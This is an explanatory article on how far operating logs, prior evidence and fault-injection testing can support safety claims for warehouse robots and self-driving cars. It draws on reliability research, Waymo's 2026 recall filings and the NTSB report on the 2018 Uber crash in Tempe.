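When the log is too short, an operator can follow the example of the FAA's interim order and change the intended use to fit the evidence, which is usually quicker than collecting more. Restarting every robot once a week, for instance, limits future runs to a length that the fleet has already covered 60 times, provided that the robots in the log also ran for full weeks. Restarting is itself an operating condition, though, so the manager should check how many restarts the log contains.

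### Events and details missing from the log

A robot that fails to detect a person usually records nothing. The demand count above came from the robots' own logs, which list only the occasions when the protective stop acted. If the lidar missed another 40 people, the true result is 600 out of 640, but the log still shows 600 out of 600 because it omits the misses from both the failures and the total.

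Finding them requires a second source that does not rely on the same lidar. The manager could have someone review a week of video from ceiling cameras and compare it with the robots' logs. If the video shows 107 people stepping in front of robots and the logs show 100 stops, she has seven cases to investigate. She can also use the comparison to estimate how many near misses the staff write down.

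Judging whether the stops that did happen were necessary is harder. Salako and Muhammad consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it intervenes and no crash follows, the intervention may have prevented one or been unnecessary. To tell which, an analyst has to reconstruct from the stored data what the car would have done without the intervention and how other people might have reacted. That requires a detailed recording of the seconds before each decision, and the answer still depends on the model used for the reconstruction.

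Their main concern is logs that record that the monitor failed but omit how. It can fail in two ways, by intervening when it should not (a false positive) or by allowing a manoeuvre that it should have stopped (a false negative). An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the protective stop on the warehouse robots exists in a good and a bad version:

| | Needless stops | Missed people |
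|---|---|---|
| Good version | 1 in 10,000 decisions | 1 in 10 million decisions |
| Bad version | 1 in 10,000 decisions | 1 in 10,000 decisions |

Recording a failure without its type can make strong evidence of danger look like weak evidence of safety. After 10,000 decisions, the log records only "one failure". The good version has a 37 per cent chance of producing exactly one failure and the bad version a 27 per cent chance, so the entry slightly favours the good version. If the failure was a missed person, however, the chances are 0.04 per cent for the good version and 13.5 per cent for the bad version, and the evidence favours the bad version by 368 to 1.

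Salako and Muhammad show that conservative Bayesian inference, a deliberately cautious method, does not remove this problem. The assessor states only the prior beliefs she can justify, then adopts the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. In their example, she starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor fails in no more than 1.09 of every 10 billion decisions, and she assumes that neither type of failure has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. She wants to become 95 per cent confident in an upper bound on the total failure probability.

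As long as the log contains no failures, the monitor needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the log would have recorded a failure's type. The type matters once a failure occurs. If the first failure comes after about 900 billion clean decisions, an assessor who knows its type needs roughly 10 trillion more before her worst-case confidence is back at 95 per cent. If she knew only that something had failed, she would calculate a number about a thousand times smaller. If the prior evidence sets a minimum only for the total failure probability, and not for each type, knowing the type leaves her with zero confidence, and no amount of clean operation restores it.

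The cautious calculation goes wrong because it finds the least favourable conclusion for a particular set of data and statistical model. If the log gives only the total number of failures, the assessor cannot suppose that good software almost never fails in the way this software just did. To treat that failure as very surprising, she must assume that good software rarely fails at all, and the long run without failures then counts in the software's favour. Once the log distinguishes the types of failure, she can suppose that good software makes one kind of error occasionally and the other almost never. A single failure of the second kind then counts heavily against the claim that the software is good.

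If a log doesn't record whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative, an assessor can still use it safely by repeating the calculation for every possible split and keeping the lowest confidence. With two failures, the possible splits are two false positives, one of each, and two false negatives. The result may be too pessimistic to be useful. Recording each failure's type when it happens avoids this problem.

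The usual calculation assumes that each decision is independent of the one before. The same paper shows that if the assessor leaves some room for doubt about this, her worst-case confidence rises at first as clean decisions accumulate, but then falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long clean run could mean that the software is good or that the car has stayed in easy conditions, and the longer the run, the better the second explanation can fit. Worst-case confidence is the lowest that her stated beliefs permit, so the result does not mean that an ordinary assessor should lose confidence with every clean week, but more weeks of the same quiet shift cannot replace a change of conditions.

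Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative, and they assume that analysts classify every decision correctly. If some failures are mislabelled, the results for real logs could differ further.

### Many rare conditions

Suppose now that the log is complete and the robots will work next year in the same conditions as before. The fleet may still have many weaknesses, each of which needs a situation too rare to have come up. Imagine 100 such conditions that the design does not handle, from a reflective balloon in an aisle to a pallet hanging from a forklift at lidar height, and let each arise once in a million robot-hours. Then

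100 × 8,400 / 1,000,000 = 0.84 expected events

and the chance of a clean log is exp(−0.84), or 43 per cent. The fleet's combined failure rate is one in 10,000 hours, and over the next year it can expect seven dangerous failures.

A single weakness that causes trouble once in 10,000 hours would give the same 0.84 expected events and 43 per cent. Neither a clean log nor a log with one failure is enough to tell the two cases apart. Repairing the weakness removes all the risk if it was the only one, but if there are 100, a perfect fix for the balloon removes 1 per cent of the risk, and the next failure will probably involve something else.

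In the second case, if engineers repair each weakness after it first appears, the ten-robot fleet needs about 693,000 hours, or nine and a half years, to halve the risk. It has about 50 dangerous failures in that time. Fifty robots would halve the risk in less than two years, but they would also have about 50 dangerous failures.

Robots meet some conditions more often than others, so the common weaknesses appear first and the first few repairs remove a large part of the risk. The remaining weaknesses are individually rare, and each further repair removes less risk. A fall in incidents after several repairs is therefore real progress, but extending that trend in a straight line will overestimate future improvement.

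### Estimating how much remains unseen

An operator can estimate how often the robots will meet something new without knowing what it will be. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of types of condition that have appeared exactly once by the total number of observations.

Suppose engineers look at the last 200 protective stops in the warehouse and sort them by cause.

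| Cause of the stop | Number of stops |
|---|---|
| Person crossing | 112 |
| Overhanging pallet | 41 |
| Another robot | 24 |
| Loose plastic wrap | 13 |
| Open gate | 4 |
| Six other causes, once each | 6 |

Six causes have appeared only once in the 200 stops, so the estimated probability that the next stop will have a new cause is 6 / 200, or 3 per cent. This is because six of the stops have a cause that does not appear among the other 199. If the next stop resembles one picked at random from the list, its cause should be new about as often.

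The log contains 600 stops for people in 8,400 hours, or one every 14 hours. If people account for the same share of all stops as in this sample, 56 per cent, the robots stop about once every 8 hours and meet a new cause about once every 260 hours. Most new causes will be harmless. But if the manager wants new causes to lead to fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the robots can mishandle no more than about one in 3,800 of them, and none of those causes has appeared in the log.

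The estimate assumes that observations are independent draws from a stable mix of conditions, so a Christmas rush or a new product range invalidates it. Ten stops caused by the same fallen box count as one observation. The result also depends on how finely the engineers sort the conditions. If they divide "person crossing" into people with ladders, people with trolleys and people kneeling, they will find more types that appear only once and estimate a larger unseen share, so they should fix the categories before they count. With only six types that appear once, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a result of zero would not mean that nothing new can happen.

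An incident log with no entries gives the operator nothing to sort, so the operator needs a record of frequent events, such as stops, detours or requests for help, in enough detail to tell their causes apart.

The coupon-collector model answers a related question for people who already have a list of types. It is named after the collector who wants a complete set of cards and gets one at random in each packet. With k equally likely types, the average number of observations needed to see them all is

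k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

For the 100 rare conditions above, this comes to 519 events. At one event per 10,000 hours, the ten robots would need 71 years, including nearly 14 spent waiting for the last condition. If some conditions are rarer than others, the wait is longer, because the rarest condition dominates it.

Both calculations can help engineers who test self-driving cars with scenarios, which are short traffic situations such as a car cutting in or a child stepping out from behind a van. The engineers sort recorded drives into scenario types and have to decide when to stop collecting. They can use the coupon-collector model to work out how many recordings would probably include every type on their list, and the Good-Turing estimate to judge how much of real traffic the list omits. If 10,000 recorded situations include 20 types that appear once, about one situation in 500 will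 be of a type that nobody has tested. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who argue that scenario testing needs a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop and how much risk remains. The two formulas meet part of that need by estimating how often new situations will arise, but they don't measure how dangerous those situations will be.

### Conditions behind Waymo's recalls in 2026

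Even a very large record can miss important conditions. Waymo, whose crash rates on surface streets are far below those of human drivers, had reported on 170 million driverless miles by March 2026. Over the rest of the year it issued four recalls, each for a traffic condition that its software mishandled. All of its cars run closely related software, so such a recall means changing the software or restricting where the cars may drive.

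| Condition | Filed | Vehicles | Events described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 6 May | 3,791 | 1, on 20 April |
| Freeway construction zones | June, amended 2 July | 3,871 | 13, on 11 April, 19 April and 18 May, plus unspecified others |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November | 4,488 | 8 from 1 October to 6 November, and 3 on 9 November |
| Police hand signals | 19 November | 4,488 | 1 collision, on 8 May |

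The flood recall followed a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety agency, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. The mistake was the decision to continue. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix.

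The construction-zone events came in groups. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. These thirteen events fit a pattern in which the cars rarely meet a certain layout of signs and cones, but several make the same mistake when they do. Treating each car as an independent trial would misjudge both how rare the condition is and how much harm it can do in one evening.

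The figures for the November recalls come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, which reports the contents of the recall documents. The filing date comes from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but the hand-signal recall involved a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that an officer directing traffic had signaled the car to stop. Other vehicles then hid the officer from view, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Stopping for an officer and handling a blocked view are both common tasks, but this failure occurred because the car had to do both at once.

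These recalls do not contradict Waymo's crash statistics. The published comparison covers only surface streets, and a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything would not count as a crash on any road. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo expanded its freeway driving only in 2025, so most of the earlier miles, however many there were, could not have exposed a problem with freeway construction.

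The sequence of events also shows why assuming that each repair removes 1 per cent of the risk can be optimistic. Waymo began updating its software for construction zones on 16 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising these zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. But from October, cars were again entering closed freeway lanes. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the country. The Straits Times reports that Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

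The two NHTSA filings report the failures but not how often cars handled a flood or a construction zone correctly. Thirteen failures could be a large share of a few dozen encounters or a tiny share of many thousands. A buyer of warehouse robots should ask the supplier for both the number of failures and the number of encounters, because a total of incident-free hours includes neither.

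## Adding prior evidence and records from earlier versions

Before the warehouse fleet's first shift, its makers had calculated the reliability of the protective stop, reviewed the software and run it in simulation, but the rule of three takes none of that work into account. The best reply to the statistical objection is therefore that a log should update the confidence already gained from design and analysis. Bayes' theorem describes how. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before seeing the log (the prior), multiplies it by the probability that a robot with that rate would have produced the log, and rescales the results so that they add up to one (the posterior).

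### Starting without prior evidence

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out what a clean record is worth to an assessor who starts with nothing, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their assessor has a flat prior, which means that she considers no failure rate more plausible than any other. After T clean hours, she gives the system this chance of surviving t more:

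T / (T + t)

The warehouse fleet has a 50 per cent chance of running another six weeks without a dangerous failure, and about a 10 per cent chance of running the next year's 73,000 hours without one. It would need 19 years without a dangerous failure before its chance of getting through the following year without one reached 95 per cent.

The flat prior also leads to the rule of three, since it gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 3.0 / T. But it is pessimistic, because it treats a rate between one and two failures per hour as no less plausible than a rate between zero and one. An afternoon of watching the robots would be enough to reject that assumption. Real assessors know more than a flat prior reflects, but Littlewood and Strigini were concerned about how much more they would need to know. To be confident in an extremely low failure rate after a short test, an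 assessor must be nearly that confident before the test begins.

Regulators differ in the evidence they require. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that the British nuclear regulator asks for a safety argument with two legs: evidence that the makers built the system well, and independent checks that include statistical testing. Western civil aviation regulators require a demonstration that the developers followed high-quality practices, but no statistical argument about design faults in software.

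### A good design or a bad one

A simple prior shows what a log can add to such evidence. Suppose an assessor has studied the warehouse robots and thinks that they have one of two designs. She gives a 90 per cent probability to a good design that fails dangerously once in ten million hours, and 10 per cent to a bad one that fails once in 10,000 hours. The good design would almost certainly produce a clean log in 8,400 hours, while the bad one would do so 43 per cent of the time. The probability of the bad design after the log is therefore

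(0.10 × 0.43) / (0.10 × 0.43 + 0.90 × 0.999) = 4.6 per cent

The log has cut her doubt by about half. How far it does so depends on how bad the bad design is.

| The bad design fails once in | Chance that it produces the clean log | Probability of the bad design afterwards (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.02% | 0.0025% |
| 10,000 hours | 43% | 4.6% |
| 100,000 hours | 92% | 9.3% |
| 1 million hours | 99% | 9.9% |

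In the bottom row, the six weeks have barely changed her estimate. Whatever the prior, a clean log of T hours is evidence only against failure rates near or above 1/T, here one failure in 8,400 hours. Lowering the probability of a bad design from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take 24,000 clean hours if the bad design fails once in 10,000 hours, and about 2.7 million hours, or 36 years of operation for this fleet, if it fails once in a million hours.

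Her remaining 4.6 per cent doubt also accounts for nearly all of the average failure rate. After the log she is 95 per cent sure that the robots fail once in ten million hours, but the average over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is one failure in 214,000 hours. Strigini (2025) gave a starker example in a talk to a working group on dependable computing. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the probability of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, and expects one in a hundred if that is wrong, the overall probability is about one in a thousand. Strigini suggested looking for a backup claim that would still hold if the main argument turned out to be wrong. If the backup claim is that the probability is no higher than one in 10,000, the overall probability falls to about one in 100,000. For a warehouse robot, the backup claim might be that its top speed is too low to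 injure an adult seriously.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The two-case prior is easy to calculate with but hard to defend. With a clean log, the answer depends heavily on the failure rate assumed for the bad design, and nobody could justify choosing one failure in 10,000 hours instead of one in 50,000. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad applied to incomplete logs, requires only the few statements about the failure rate that an assessor can support.

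*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) used this method to recalculate how many test miles a self-driving car needs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the results. The assessor gives a probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, a very low rate of fatal crashes per mile. The assessor is also certain that the rate is no lower than some tiny minimum, because a tyre can fail on a motorway however good the software is.

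Infinitely many priors agree with these statements. The method updates all of them with the driving record and keeps the lowest resulting confidence that the true rate is below a required bound p. For a clean record, Zhao and colleagues proved that the lowest value comes from a prior with just two points. The probability θ sits exactly at ε, and the remaining 1 − θ sits just above p. The good case is then as bad as the assessor's statement allows, and the bad case is so close to acceptable that a clean record counts against it as little as possible. After n clean miles the confidence is

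θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and the distance needed for 95 per cent is approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

They took p to be the death rate of American drivers from Kalra and Paddock's study, and set the goal, ε, a hundred times lower. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which uses the driving record alone, requires 275 million. With these figures, the cautious calculation requires more driving than the classical one when prior confidence is below about 50 per cent.

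Prior evidence also reduces the test distance for robots with less demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues considered a robot that inspects offshore rigs, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required bound of one in 1,000. They found that 90 per cent prior confidence reduces the distance needed to below 1,000 miles, while the classical method requires two to three times as much.

Suppose the warehouse manager is 90 per cent confident that her robots meet a goal of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The six clean weeks then support a bound of one failure in 11,200 hours, compared with one in 2,800 without that confidence. A bound of one failure in a million hours would still take 830,000 clean hours, or 11 years for the ten robots instead of 41.

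The gain comes entirely from θ. An assessor who starts 95 per cent confident needs no incident-free hours to finish at 95 per cent, so the source of that starting confidence is the first thing to check in such an argument. Zhao and colleagues propose looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long service. They would then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data. They expect the strongest evidence to come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The warehouse robot's protective stop is such a subsystem, but a good verification record for stops in general may not cover one that shares its lidar and lidar driver software with the navigation system.

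No amount of incident-free driving will support a bound lower than ε, because the assessor's starting statements give no reason to believe in anything lower.

Failures greatly increase the mileage needed under this method. To claim a fatality rate of 0.87 per 100 million miles after 43 deaths, an assessor with a flat prior would need 6.4 billion miles, while the cautious assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would need 79 billion. After one death and with a stricter bound, the figures are 1.15 billion and 3.9 billion. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior is one in which a good car's rate is at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Even one death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is not good. A higher, better-supported floor would reduce these distances considerably, so a company that expects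 some failures has good reason to work out what its floor is.

### Staged deployment

Operators often start with a few robots in one building and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's 2022 paper gives this practice a mathematical basis. It focuses on the probability that the fleet will have no mishap over a limited future period, rather than on a bound on the failure rate. A regulator or an insurer can use this probability directly, and it takes much less evidence to support.

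The argument relies on the possibility that the design has no dangerous fault at all. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence in this. If the design does have a fault, let s be the chance that it would nevertheless have survived the clean period so far. For a future period r times as long as the past one, the probability of no mishap is

[θ + (1 − θ) × s¹⁺ʳ] / [θ + (1 − θ) × s]

Nobody knows s, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the smallest result. That value is an intermediate one, because a design that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably survive the next period too.

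With θ at 90 per cent, the warehouse fleet has at least a 97 per cent chance of running another six weeks without a mishap due to its design, compared with 50 per cent under the flat prior. Its chance of running another year without one is at least 93 per cent. If the operator requires a 95 per cent chance, the fleet may run for about 26,000 more hours, or 3.1 times its past exposure, before she needs to review the evidence. Bishop and colleagues call this limit the confidence horizon. Ten robots would reach it in 19 weeks and fifty robots in less than four. If those hours also pass without a mishap, the total record is about 34,600 hours and the next horizon is about 108,000, enough to run fifty robots for 15 weeks. Each stage without a mishap therefore allows more hours in the next, and the operator can keep the risk constant by adjusting how fast she adds robots.

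The result is again very sensitive to θ. At 50 per cent prior confidence, the horizon after the six clean weeks falls to about 1,700 hours, or eight and a half days. Before the first stage there is no operating record, so the people who work beside the robots in those first weeks rely on θ alone.

Staged deployment needs the same conditions as the rule of three: an unchanged system, a stable mix of demands, independent failures and a complete log. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. They distinguish cars sold to millions of people for use on any road from vehicles with a limited task in a protected setting, such as a self-moving crane in a factory or a driverless metro train. The conditions are easier to meet for the crane. A warehouse robot is much more like the crane than the car, provided the operator does not move it to a busier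 floor partway through the deployment.

Doubts about whether tests are independent can make worst-case confidence fall during a long run without failures, but they need not defeat this kind of argument. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after such a run, assuming independence can give the most optimistic confidence that the assessor's beliefs permit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), however, considers a nuclear protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it has no faults. For such a system, tests without failures never reduce confidence in the bound, even if the tests may be correlated. Simplicity therefore helps a safety argument considerably, but it is hard to imagine anyone justifying 70 per cent confidence that a complete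 navigation system built on machine learning has no faults.

### Records from other sites and earlier software

Robots rarely stay the same for as long as these calculations require. The warehouse fleet will receive an update in autumn, and the operator may open a second building. She usually knows that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one, and neither discarding the earlier hours nor counting them in full reflects that knowledge.

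Zhao and colleagues use a probability, φ, to express the assessor's confidence that the new version, or the new city, has a fatality rate no higher than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim above. If φ is 100 per cent, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent it needs 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million.

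The last figure is odd, because an assessor who ignored the old version and started with 90 per cent confidence in the new one would need only 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two calculations start from different beliefs. In the calculation behind the last figure, the assessor has stated her confidence that the old version meets the engineering goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. They also found that an extremely long clean record for the old version eventually increases the miles the new one needs, because the least favourable explanation becomes that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not.

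The same formula shows how long the warehouse fleet must run after the update before the manager can claim the same bound for the new software as for the old, one failure in 11,200 hours. If she is 99 per cent confident that the update made nothing worse, the fleet needs about 2,300 clean hours, or eleven days. At 90 per cent confidence it needs about 14,000 hours, or ten weeks, which is longer than the original log. A supplier can therefore save the operator weeks of cautious running by showing, through regression tests and a narrow list of changes, that an update is harmless.

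Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated how much driving in one set of conditions counts as evidence for another when the vehicle is unchanged. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, when it should meet fewer adverse scenarios. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. She is 80 per cent confident, for each season separately, that it fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 failure-free summer ones.

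Winter scenarios help at an exchange rate of about eight to one, but only up to a limit. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the first 1,000 from winter raise the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 per cent. Further winter scenarios add less and less, because they cannot remove her 10 per cent doubt about the comparison. The rate would also differ with other starting beliefs, and it depends on a move to easier conditions. A warehouse manager preparing for the Christmas rush is moving to harder ones, and she could hardly claim 90 per cent confidence that December is no worse than May. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their figure does not apply to the autumn update either.

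### Fixing faults and keeping the hours

Developers often run a robot until something goes wrong, fix the cause, and resume, adding all the hours to one total. Once every known fault is fixed, the supplier presents that total as if it were a clean record. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this approach fly-fix-fly and objects to using it as a safety argument. Each fix creates a new system with no operating hours, and if a robot has a great many rare faults, fixing those that happened to appear leaves most of them in place.

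Suppose a fleet has ten dangerous failures in 8,400 hours, each from a different cause, and the supplier repairs all ten perfectly. If the failures no longer count, as the supplier claims, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in 2,800 hours. But ten causes that each appeared once are a sign that many others exist. The Good-Turing estimate of the rate of failures from new causes is 10 / 8,400, or one in 840 hours, and the repairs do not reduce it, so the supplier's upper bound is less than a third of the best estimate.

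A developer might argue that the trend is still evidence, since failures become rarer as fixes accumulate. Zhao and colleagues tested how well such trends predict the future, using 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the automated system. They fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate a falling failure rate, and found that the forecasts could be useful for planning tests after correcting the models for their past errors.

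They reject the same forecasts as evidence of safety. A falling trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and the version about to go into service always has the least data. If the latest update made things much worse, the model would keep predicting progress until the next failure came surprisingly early. Disengagement counts are also a poor measure of danger. Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes miss a hazard and avoid an accident only by luck. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, which would reduce the count because they were missing more hazards.

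The hours before a fix still have some value. If an engineer can show that a repair changed only one module, the earlier hours are evidence about the rest of the robot. The assessor can then use them as in the comparison of versions above, with a stated confidence that the repair made nothing worse, but she has to keep the failures in the record. Bishop and colleagues report that Koopman and his colleagues advocate a safety case that developers keep updating with evidence from the field. The standard UL 4600 includes this approach.

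### "Proven in use"

Some suppliers argue that a component's long record of operation elsewhere proves it reliable, an argument known in safety standards as "proven in use". For software, guidance in an annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 uses the same mathematics as the rule of three to convert failure-free operation into a safety integrity level.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider the 2010 edition of the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. In a typical case they describe, a client wants to use an operating system for a level 3 safety function, which allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times the 30 million needed for 95 per cent confidence. But they conclude that "plugging in the numbers" will generally not work, because the conditions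 behind the formula do not hold. The table applies their main conditions to the warehouse robots.

| Condition in Ladkin and Littlewood | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The new use has an identical distribution of inputs | A new building, season or product range breaks it |
| Every failure is detected and recorded, including those that other failures mask | The robots do not record people whom they fail to detect |
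| The software starts each run from a defined state, or behaves as if it did | The protective stop may qualify, but navigation that updates its own map probably does not |
| The probability of failure stays constant | An overflowing counter or a filling disk breaks it |
| No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the result | Someone has to look for one |

Systems that store readings can still meet the condition on the starting state. Some nuclear protection systems collect measurements over a short period, act if necessary and then reset, so each use is independent of the one before. A temperature monitor that stores recent readings can also qualify if engineers treat the whole sequence of readings as a single input. This approach is much harder to apply to an operating system that runs for months, because each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one input and the same sequence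 is unlikely ever to occur twice.

Ladkin and Littlewood mean "identical" literally. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its normal function, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs match in every other respect. Such a strict condition would rule out nearly every practical reuse of operating experience, and a stated doubt like φ seems a more workable way to handle small differences, though the example shows why that doubt should seldom be zero.

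Their example of an unnoticed influence concerns a moderately critical piece of software whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The software did not need to know its location, and the developers had deliberately avoided using GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

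## Deciding whether to wait for a fault or provoke it

The assessors with the GPS jammer chose when the signal failed and were watching the software at that moment. An operator who relies on a clean log waits for the fault to occur in ordinary operation. If the robot cannot handle it, the operator first learns of the problem from a dangerous failure, at working speed and perhaps beside a person.

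### The cost of waiting

Suppose the warehouse manager wants to know how reliably the protective stop works when a lidar returns stale data. She decides to wait for 299 such faults, because handling all of them would support a claim of 99 per cent coverage. In the earlier example, stale data arises once in 200 robot-hours, or about once a day across the fleet, so she will wait about 299 days. If the stop fails in 5 per cent of cases, about 15 robots will fail to stop in that time. A person is in the path in one case in twenty, so it is slightly more likely than not that at least one of those robots will drive at somebody.

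Even then she may not get an answer. Because only 4 per cent of dangerous failures reach the log, the 15 failures would produce 0.6 entries on average, with a 55 per cent chance of no entries at all. To count the failures, she needs robots that store every stale scan and every stop.

A manager with such robots would halt the fleet at the first failure rather than let all 15 happen. The first failure comes on average at the 20th fault, about three weeks in. Halting then limits the harm but leaves the estimate imprecise, since one failure at the 20th fault is compatible with a failure probability between about 0.1 and 18 per cent. Once engineers have repaired the stop, the count restarts at zero and she faces another 299 days with people in the aisles. For a fault that arises once in 10,000 robot-hours, each round would take 41 years. Staged deployment exposes fewer people at a time but makes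 the wait longer.

Engineers could instead put one robot behind a fence with a dummy in its path and feed it old scans. At two minutes a trial, they would finish 299 trials in about ten hours. A stop that fails in 5 per cent of cases would still fail about 15 times, but the robot would hit the dummy rather than a person. If they repaired the stop that evening, they could repeat all the trials the next day.

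### Koopman and Wagner's case for fault injection

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) made an early case for provoking faults in self-driving cars. It first estimated how much driving would be needed if testers waited instead. New York's 13,437 medallion taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, one per 134 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse, about as far as all the taxis together drive in five months. Koopman and Wagner considered even this figure optimistic, given the assumptions behind it.

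Koopman and Wagner also doubted that ordinary miles cover the right conditions. Software based on machine learning in effect takes its requirements from its training data, and it may behave unexpectedly in moderately rare cases missing from that data. People cannot reliably predict which cases those are, because two scenes that look almost the same to a person may produce different responses. Koopman and Wagner compared uneventful test miles to white swans and advised testers to create black swans by injecting faults.

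Their method, robustness testing, feeds combinations of valid and invalid values into the software's interfaces. Tests of the whole vehicle can use corrupted lidar data. In a project at NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon, testers found software that failed when clock times jumped or ran backwards, ran out of memory on large arrays, or did not reject stale data, which is the warehouse fault. According to Koopman and Wagner, such tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing missed, including basic design errors and missing backups. They don't report how many defects they found or how many hours of field testing had missed them, so the claim rests on their experience. It is still plausible, because a field test includes stale data only when a lidar happens to produce it.

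Unplanned faults are also hard to study afterwards. Many robots plan a path by generating random candidates and picking the best. An engineer who controls the random numbers may be able to reproduce a result when testing the path planner alone. But a complete robot is so sensitive to its starting conditions that exact repetition can be practically impossible, and Koopman and Wagner report that getting a robot to show a particular behaviour takes significant effort. Tests on a stand are also hard to repeat exactly, but the engineer knows which fault she introduced and when, and she can run the trial 50 times and count the outcomes. After an unplanned failure in the aisle, she may have only one incomplete recording and several possible causes.

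### Whether a human supervisor makes waiting acceptable

Having a person watch the robot and take over when something goes wrong is often proposed as a safeguard, but it does not always prevent accidents. Uber was testing its self-driving cars with such a person on board when one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

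The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph and was about 110 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

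The operator was the only safeguard left. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when doing so would only make a crash less severe, and relied on her to step in. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. Supervision can therefore work, but the investigators ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of experience or knowledge of the system. They described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it.

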